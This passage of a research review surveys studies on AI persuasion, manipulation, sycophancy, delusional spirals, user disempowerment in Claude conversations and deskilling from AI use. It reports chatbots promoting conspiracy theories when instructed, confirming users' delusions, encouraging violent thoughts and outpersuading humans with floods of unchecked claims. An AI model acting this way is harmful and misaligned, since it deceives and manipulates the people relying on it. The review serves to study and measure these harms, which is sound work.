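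*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win £1,000. In a separate test, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI than after an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence.

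Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters whom they had coached against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had linked part of an AI's advantage over paid human persuaders to emphatic wording, but in this study the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans.

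People could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Rational persuasion is supposed to let people examine the evidence, but nobody can examine 37 claims in 15 minutes. A test that looks only for guilt, fear and false urgency will miss this kind of pressure, because a reply with a dozen plausible claims may contain none of DeepMind's eight cues.

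Testers will also be misled if they measure opinions and assume that actions follow. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But how much a version of the AI changed opinions did not significantly predict how many signatures it produced (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). Concentrating on facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it worked well for changing opinions. The AI changed the minds of people who disagreed, but it won signatures mainly from people who already agreed and hadn't yet acted.

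### Whether the danger is exaggerated

A sceptic could accept all these results and still not be alarmed, because the effects fade. A month after the political conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change remained. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's effect among people who answered a follow-up survey fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Researchers also paid the participants for their time, whereas a voter at home can close the chat. And if AI persuades people mostly by giving them facts, it could leave them better informed.

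AI can correct false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When ordinary GPT-4o argued against the theory, belief in it fell by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, in line with earlier work. Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory than when it argued for one.

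But when the same model argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. People rated the misleading AI higher for the strength of its arguments and for telling them something new. With three newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4), belief rose by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to mislead people and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points even when it was told to promote them.

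Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the effect of its promotion of conspiracies to 4.6 points and left its corrections about as effective as before. Some of the effect remained, partly because a model can mislead people by choosing which true statements to present. Whether AI informs or misleads people therefore depends heavily on its instructions and on whether it follows them.

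A later correction also reversed the effect. After GPT-4o had promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims, and they ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. This is encouraging, but they were told immediately that an AI had misled them and which claims were false. Someone deceived by a chatbot outside an experiment would first have to discover the deception.

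The sceptic's other points are stronger for election campaigns than for assistants. A campaign's chatbot has to win a stranger's attention and hold it until polling day. Ruth opens her assistant because she needs it, just as the book buyers had to use their chatbot to choose a book. If it misleads her in the morning, the decision letter may go out that afternoon, and changing her mind ten months later won't help Daniel. People also talk to chatbots more than once, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

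For a yes-or-no decision, the share of people who change sides is also more informative than the average shift in points, which doesn't show how many switched. In the contest with human persuaders, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

### Obstacles to better tests

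Researchers can't ethically cause the harm they most want to measure. DeepMind's participants risked only a small bonus, and Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions and screened out people with mental or physical health conditions. These precautions are right, but the screening excludes some of the people manipulation is most likely to hurt. Experiments may therefore underestimate the worst harm, although people may also be easier to persuade when little is at stake. Studying people's past conversations with chatbots avoids part of this problem and can also detect sycophancy over many turns.

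Measuring propensity doesn't put people at risk, but it needs a reliable judge. On clear examples, DeepMind's judge agreed with outside experts 94.8% of the time. On a harder set, built from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. The researchers then compared a small sample of the judge's and ordinary raters' labels with those of experts, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge scored 0.15 and the ordinary raters scored −0.046. A score of 0.15 means that the judge and the experts barely agreed on what counted as a cue, though the researchers find some reassurance in the judge's lead over the ordinary raters.

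False alarms probably don't explain most of the 8.8%, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model simply helped someone decide. The judge may still make more mistakes with one-sided arguments. For example, a model's warning to Ruth that missing a fraudulent claim could bring an audit might be an appeal to fear or useful information, depending on how likely the audit is, and a judge that sees only the reply has no way to determine that.

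A developer can also use a language model to simulate the user. DeepMind's simulated users, who had different levels of knowledge and resistance, encountered manipulative cues more than twice as often as real people did. The cues appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% with only a covert goal, compared with 30.3% and 8.8% for real people. The team thinks that simulated and real participants behave differently in conversation. The researchers could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person was involved, so the instructions may account for some of the difference.

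In both cases, steering roughly tripled the number of cues. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for comparing two versions of a model, even if developers can't use them to estimate how often real users will encounter manipulation. They are even less useful for measuring efficacy, because a language model's statement that it has changed its mind is not a real action, such as buying something or signing a petition.

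Better measurement could also help people who want to manipulate others. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 of their political conversations to train a model that predicted which reply would change a person's opinion most. When a small open model used these predictions to choose among at least 12 possible replies, its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used simulated environments both to test models and to train them, and even small models became significantly more persuasive. *Position* calls for researchers to formalise attacks as well as defences, which carries the same risk.

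Steinhardt, who wants to use simulated people in cognitive security tests, agrees that this risk is important but thinks simulations would help testers more than abusers. A simulated user only has to be realistic enough in the short term to draw out the behaviour a model would show a real person. Researchers need real people to study long-term effects anyway. A company that can already experiment on its own users would gain little from a simulation. Outside testers don't have such users, and simulations would let them put every model through the same conversations.

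His reply is convincing for large companies but less so for a small fraud operation, which, like an honest tester, has no pool of users and would therefore gain from a simulation. The danger depends on what the simulation predicts. One that only brings out a model's manipulative replies gives a fraudster little help because, as the Gemini study found, more cues don't reliably change more minds. Records that show which replies changed people's minds are much more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations from their contest and withheld the rest, partly to protect personal data and partly because others could use conversations labelled with their results to train persuasive models. Sabour and colleagues did publish their manipulative instructions, arguing that a hidden goal accounted for nearly all of the effect and that anyone can write one.

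## Finding harm in long and personal conversations

Most experiments on manipulation measure what a chatbot with a hidden goal achieves in one short conversation. Some harm develops more slowly and without a hidden goal. Suppose Ruth goes home upset and tells a chatbot that her manager left her out of a meeting. The chatbot says that this must have hurt. The next evening she mentions a curt email, and it agrees that the two incidents fit together. Three weeks later she is convinced that her manager wants to get rid of her, and the chatbot is drafting her resignation letter.

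A tester who read any one of these replies would probably pass it. Nobody else sees the conversation, and Ruth contributes to the process by choosing which incidents to report. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that this kind of harm comes from how a relationship develops, because the same sympathetic words might console one user and strengthen another's delusion. They present no data, but their argument suggests that testers should compare Ruth's beliefs at the start with her beliefs at the end.

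### How chatbots learn to agree

Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it. A slight taste for agreement can grow along the way. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to Ruth's story about the meeting. One reply takes her side, the other asks whether her manager might have had another reason, and 60 raters prefer the first. The reward model then learns to score the first reply 0.41 higher, because that lead corresponds to odds of 60 to 40. If training reaches its ideal result under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, then:

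new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(lead ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot originally took Ruth's side half the time and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1, so it takes her side 98% of the time. Forty of the 100 raters preferred the other reply, but users will hardly ever see one like it. Real training doesn't fully reach this result and developers mix in other signals, so the calculation only illustrates how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

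*Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which human raters, and models trained on their choices, often preferred sycophantic answers to truthful corrections. In another study it cites, questions as simple as "Are you sure?" made models change their answers 46% of the time.

Newer models still change their answers under pressure. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions. When challenged, the model was 59.6% accurate with ordinary settings and 81.9% accurate with instructions to put accuracy before agreement.

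### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly but can still become deluded. Suppose she wants to know whether vaccines are safe and initially considers either answer equally likely. In each round, she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two relevant facts and mentions one. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.

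An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. The user assumes every reply is impartial, so each one multiplies or divides her odds that the false claim is true by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the claim once the replies supporting it outnumber the rest by 12.

The team simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users of an impartial chatbot almost never became sure of the falsehood, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Making just one reply in ten sycophantic raised the rate significantly. The simulated chatbot supports whatever the user says without trying to convince her of anything, and chance at the start of the conversation determines which way her beliefs move.

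Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem. When the user voices the false opinion, a sycophantic chatbot can find support for it in at least one of two true facts 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas an impartial chatbot would mention a supporting fact 40% of the time. When the user voices the true opinion, the sycophantic chatbot mentions a misleading fact only if both facts mislead, or 16% of the time. If every reply is sycophantic, a user who is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood will therefore hear more evidence for it than against it, and will tend to become surer.

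Warning users also helped. Warned users worked out how sycophantic the chatbot was as they talked to it, and they became sure of the falsehood much less often. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still became sure of it more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they tended to notice the sycophancy and disregard the chatbot's replies. Warned users fared worse with the chatbot that told only the truth than with the one that made things up, probably because selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

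The simulated user can't check claims with friends or newspapers, and she treats 100 replies as 100 independent pieces of evidence. The simulated rates therefore can't predict how often real people spiral. But the simulation does show that careful reasoning is not enough to prevent a spiral when someone else selects the evidence.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a related result. Suppose a clue makes rule A 70% likely and rule B 30% likely. Of 100 people who reason correctly, about 70 will suggest A to a chatbot and 30 will suggest B. If the chatbot gives everyone examples that fit their own suggestion, the group still splits 70 to 30, but everyone becomes nearly certain of their own suggestion.

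They tested this on 557 people, who saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people typically guess a narrower rule, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 supplied a new sequence between rounds.

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
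|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on what to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. It did this by giving valid examples, such as 8-10-12, which fits the rule. It may have interpreted a guess as a request for examples, so the effect didn't necessarily come from training on ratings. Participants also had nothing at stake in the number puzzle, unlike Ruth, whose job was at stake.

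### Sycophantic chatbots and real people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other was not sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale (25%). They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point (10%).

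The effects were larger among 1,605 people who read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. Giving the reply a warmer tone, or telling people that a human had written it, made no significant difference. The team also found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time.

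Political views can shift in the same way. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye et al., 2025), 3,285 people talked to chatbots about subjects such as gun control. Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. One-sided facts drove the change in views, and validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. A monitor that checks only for flattery could therefore miss the one-sided facts that change people's views.

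These experiments show that a sycophantic chatbot distorts people's judgement more than a frank one. They provide less evidence about whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI advice, so part of their effect may come from the frank chatbot persuading people to apologise. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues included a control group, who chatted about cats and dogs. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' study.

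Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the best evidence that the danger is smaller than it looks. They gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 economic and social tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people who had talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not, and did slightly better on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

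A more sycophantic version of the chatbot reduced this moderating effect but still did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot, probably because its useful information outweighed its bias. The result held about equally for moral and non-moral tasks. However, an economic game has fixed rules that a chatbot can explain, whereas in a quarrel it has only Ruth's side and may have little to add.

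None of these experiments lasted long. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, but by the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. The differences are small. The chatbots also kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the study can't show what happens with products that do.

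A separate study of 1,099 people, by the same team, complicates the findings on conflict. One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did.

Evidence on whether people want agreement is mixed. In Ibrahim and colleagues' research, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In the 2025 preprint of Cheng and colleagues' paper, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. In Naveed and Fain's study, people rated the accuracy-first chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than an ordinary one, but they did not rate deliberately sycophantic versions any higher than the ordinary one. People may dislike being contradicted more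 than they want extra flattery. If so, ordinary chatbots could already be about as agreeable as their users like.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from mid-December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?* to find out how often such problems arise in ordinary use. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The team used Clio, a privacy-preserving tool that groups similar conversations and summarises each group, to study patterns without reading through users' messages.

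They looked for three kinds of disempowerment potential, all of which could appear in Ruth's conversations:

- Reality distortion potential is the risk that a user comes away with false beliefs. If Ruth's manager left her out of the meeting by mistake, Ruth has one.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user hands moral judgements to the AI, as when Ruth asks whether her manager is a bad person and accepts the verdict.
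- Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over actions that ought to express their own values, such as writing a resignation letter.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which the team counts as making harm more likely, not as harm itself. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users each day.

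Rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and below 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A developer that monitors only the overall rate could miss a serious problem in personal advice.

Reality distortion potential came most often from sycophantic agreement and rarely from outright invention. Typically, a user brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. In the worst groups, Claude answered claims of secret surveillance or divine identity with words like "CONFIRMED". Most of these conversations escalated, much as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

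Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had written. Many of these users regretted it immediately, with comments like "it wasn't me". Most users with false beliefs expressed no regret, because they still held those beliefs. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore hear mainly about regretted actions rather than false beliefs.

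Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Training on such ratings could therefore reward replies that harm users.

The researchers also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude draft 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, for instance by ending with a claim to confirm, and kept the 360 most likely to draw such replies. Claude then wrote 32 replies to each. When the researchers selected the reply that the preference model scored highest, the share of disempowering replies changed little as the number of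 replies to choose from grew. Unlike users' apparent preferences, the model's scores did not favour disempowering replies, but training on those scores alone would not remove them.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was spread over several months. Conversations on personal subjects became more common, but the rate of moderate and severe potential also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. If better models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people click to complain about them, and personal conversations become a larger share of those rated. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

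The absolute rates are less certain than their decimals suggest. The classifier came within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but this is a weak check on a four-level scale, because a classifier that called everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". False alarms also inflate a rate more when the harm is rare. If the classifier wrongly called one in 2,000 harmless conversations severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

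The study could also undercount harm, because the first filter missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations and the team could not follow users from one conversation to the next. If Ruth started a new chat every evening, each might look harmless. Comparisons between subjects are probably more reliable than the rates. Other developers can make the same comparisons because the team published its prompts.

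### Delusions after long chatbot use

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra and colleagues, who take his story from the *New York Times*, also cite press reports of almost 300 cases collected by a support organisation, the Human Line Project, and of at least 14 deaths linked to such episodes. The press often calls these episodes "AI psychosis", though delusions are only one symptom of psychosis.

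*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from the complete chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to run much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

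The logs show more clearly than any doctor's notes could that chatbots affirmed delusions and sometimes added to them. They can't be used to estimate how common this is, because the participants volunteered and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group, so the 80% figure may partly reflect how chatbots talk to everyone.

It is harder still to show that a chatbot caused someone's illness. Someone who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot because of the illness, and people have long worked new technology into their delusions. A paper from 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and many of them would have developed delusions that year without it. Torres's story is suggestive because he first used the chatbot for office work, but one person's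 history can't show what would have happened without it. A chatbot could also make an existing illness worse without having started it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to follow many users over time, with records of their health before they started using chatbots.

*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) gives a philosophical account of how such beliefs form. It draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across a person and their tools, such as a notebook used to remember things. A chatbot can store a false belief as a notebook does, but it can also affirm the belief and build on it, as the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* explains, so the delusion develops between user and chatbot. On this view, it may be pointless to ask whether Torres or the chatbot invented the false universe. The account fits the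 logs and the Claude data, where chatbots distorted users' beliefs more by agreeing with them than by inventing things. It can't show how often this happens or who is most at risk, but it suggests that testing the chatbot's replies for factual errors would miss much of the process.

### When people want to defer

A sceptic could say that Sharma and colleagues have mistaken convenience for harm. Ruth may ask for a resignation letter because she is tired and knows exactly what she wants to say, and she loses nothing if the letter says it. People often defer to doctors and lawyers too, and a high rating may just mean that the advice was good.

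Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They say deference is harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values. A transcript seldom reveals those values, so they measure the potential for harm. They compare it to the power a doctor has over a patient, which creates a risk even when the doctor uses it well. The rates for value judgements and actions therefore count situations in which harm could happen, and nobody knows what share of them led to harm. The team detected no case in which a user had adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own.

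The objection is weaker for false beliefs. Ruth may want to hand over her letter, but she presumably doesn't want to be wrong about her manager. But the classifier has no more information about the manager than the chatbot does. It may, for example, flag a chatbot for calling someone's partner abusive when the partner really is.

Developers could learn more by asking consenting users, some weeks after a decision, whether they still stand by it. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and studies that follow people across many conversations. Even these methods would miss people who remain convinced of something false, so researchers would also need to check some beliefs against outside evidence. In Ruth's case, somebody would have to ask the manager about the meeting.

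## Tracking what happens to unaided judgement over time

Ruth's beliefs about her manager changed in three weeks, but her skill at work would probably change more slowly. Before the office had an assistant, she often worked out a driver's profit from his bank statements. After a year of accepting the assistant's figure, she may miss costs that she used to spot. This would be deskilling, which means losing the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with AI. Her everyday work may not show the loss, because the assistant makes up for it.

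To find out, the office has to take the assistant away and see what she can still do. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the change in a person's unaided ability as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is the ability at the start and K₁ the ability after a period of using AI. The office also needs to know how people without AI changed over the same period:

effect of AI = ΔK with AI − ΔK without AI

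Suppose Ruth's team got 80 of 100 claims right unaided before the assistant arrived and 78 a year later, while a team without the assistant improved from 80 to 83 through practice. The score of Ruth's team fell by only two, but it would have risen to 83 with the same improvement, so the assistant lowered it by five.

Before-and-after studies measure both K₀ and K₁ but often have no comparison group, so a busier office or harder cases can look like an effect of AI. In randomised experiments, researchers assign access to AI at random, then test everyone without it. A difference between the groups is good evidence that AI caused it, but most of these experiments last about an hour. Long-term panels follow thousands of people through months or years of ordinary use, but participants choose how much to use AI.

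When people choose whether to use AI, researchers can misjudge how it affects their skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. The help may have held them back, or people who were worse at the puzzles may have been more likely to ask for it.

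### Doctors who search for polyps

The best-known deskilling study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The study included only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years of experience. The fall remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex.

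But the centres' patients and workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the team had no record of how long each search took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients probably still differed in ways the adjustments missed.

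With the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Lost skill could explain this only if the software made up for about half of the loss, whereas hurried doctors or healthier patients would have lowered the detection rate both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors working without it had already lost some skill.

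*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
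| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice in between, which could hide a loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall to roughly 23% is within the margin of error, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded the smallest polyps.

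Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing their skill, perhaps because they were used to the software pointing things out. The office could check for the same pattern by testing Ruth on her first day without the assistant and again a few weeks later.

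Other colonoscopy research is mostly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this result. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, though they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial makes a large, lasting loss less likely.

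### People who are still learning

The colonoscopy doctors already had the skill that AI might erode, but a caseworker who joins Ruth's office after the assistant is introduced may never learn to judge cases unaided. The evidence for this second risk is stronger because it includes randomised experiments.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had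 made more errors and had to fix them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Four programmers who let it write everything averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may already have been better learners who asked better questions.

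*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people lost access to AI without warning. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then everyone did three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

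That experiment exaggerated the gap because the team excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it, since weak solvers in that group could get the answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, the team screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI again solved fewer problems and skipped more.

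The people without AI had practised more, and those who lost access to it may have become less willing to make an effort, especially as their pay didn't depend on their answers. Ten minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were free to use AI scored higher when tested without it, on the same day and a week later. The table compares average unaided scores in these experiments, as percentages.

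| What people worked on | With AI earlier | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programming library | 50 | 67 |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57 | 74 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71 | 77 |
| Reading comprehension | 76 | 89 |
| New topic, same day | 64 | 56 |
| New topic, a week later | 54 | 50 |

The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could, whereas Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them according to their performance. Most students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and only 9% had it do the work for them. Those 9% submitted better essays on the first day but had no advantage a week later. The tests also measured different things. An explanation can teach someone facts about gene editing, but finding errors in code takes practice. A benefits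 office that rewards caseworkers for closing claims quickly is more like the programming experiment.

An AI tool's design also affects how well people perform without it. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Ordinary GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable loss in the exam.

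Few experiments test people again long after they have used AI. In one by Barcaui, students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days than those who had studied without one. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students twice. At the later test, 41% of those who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the rest. The AI group also did worse on the rest of the test, which matters because forgetting a line of code is less serious than failing to understand it.

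Studies that track people over time suggest that similar effects occur outside the laboratory. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. Fan cites data from an online learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. A teacher who saw only the homework or the unsupervised tests would have thought that students were learning more.

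The harm does not seem to affect everyone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-reliant practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Ruth's ten years of experience may therefore protect her better than a new colleague's training protects them.

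### Surveys and brain recordings

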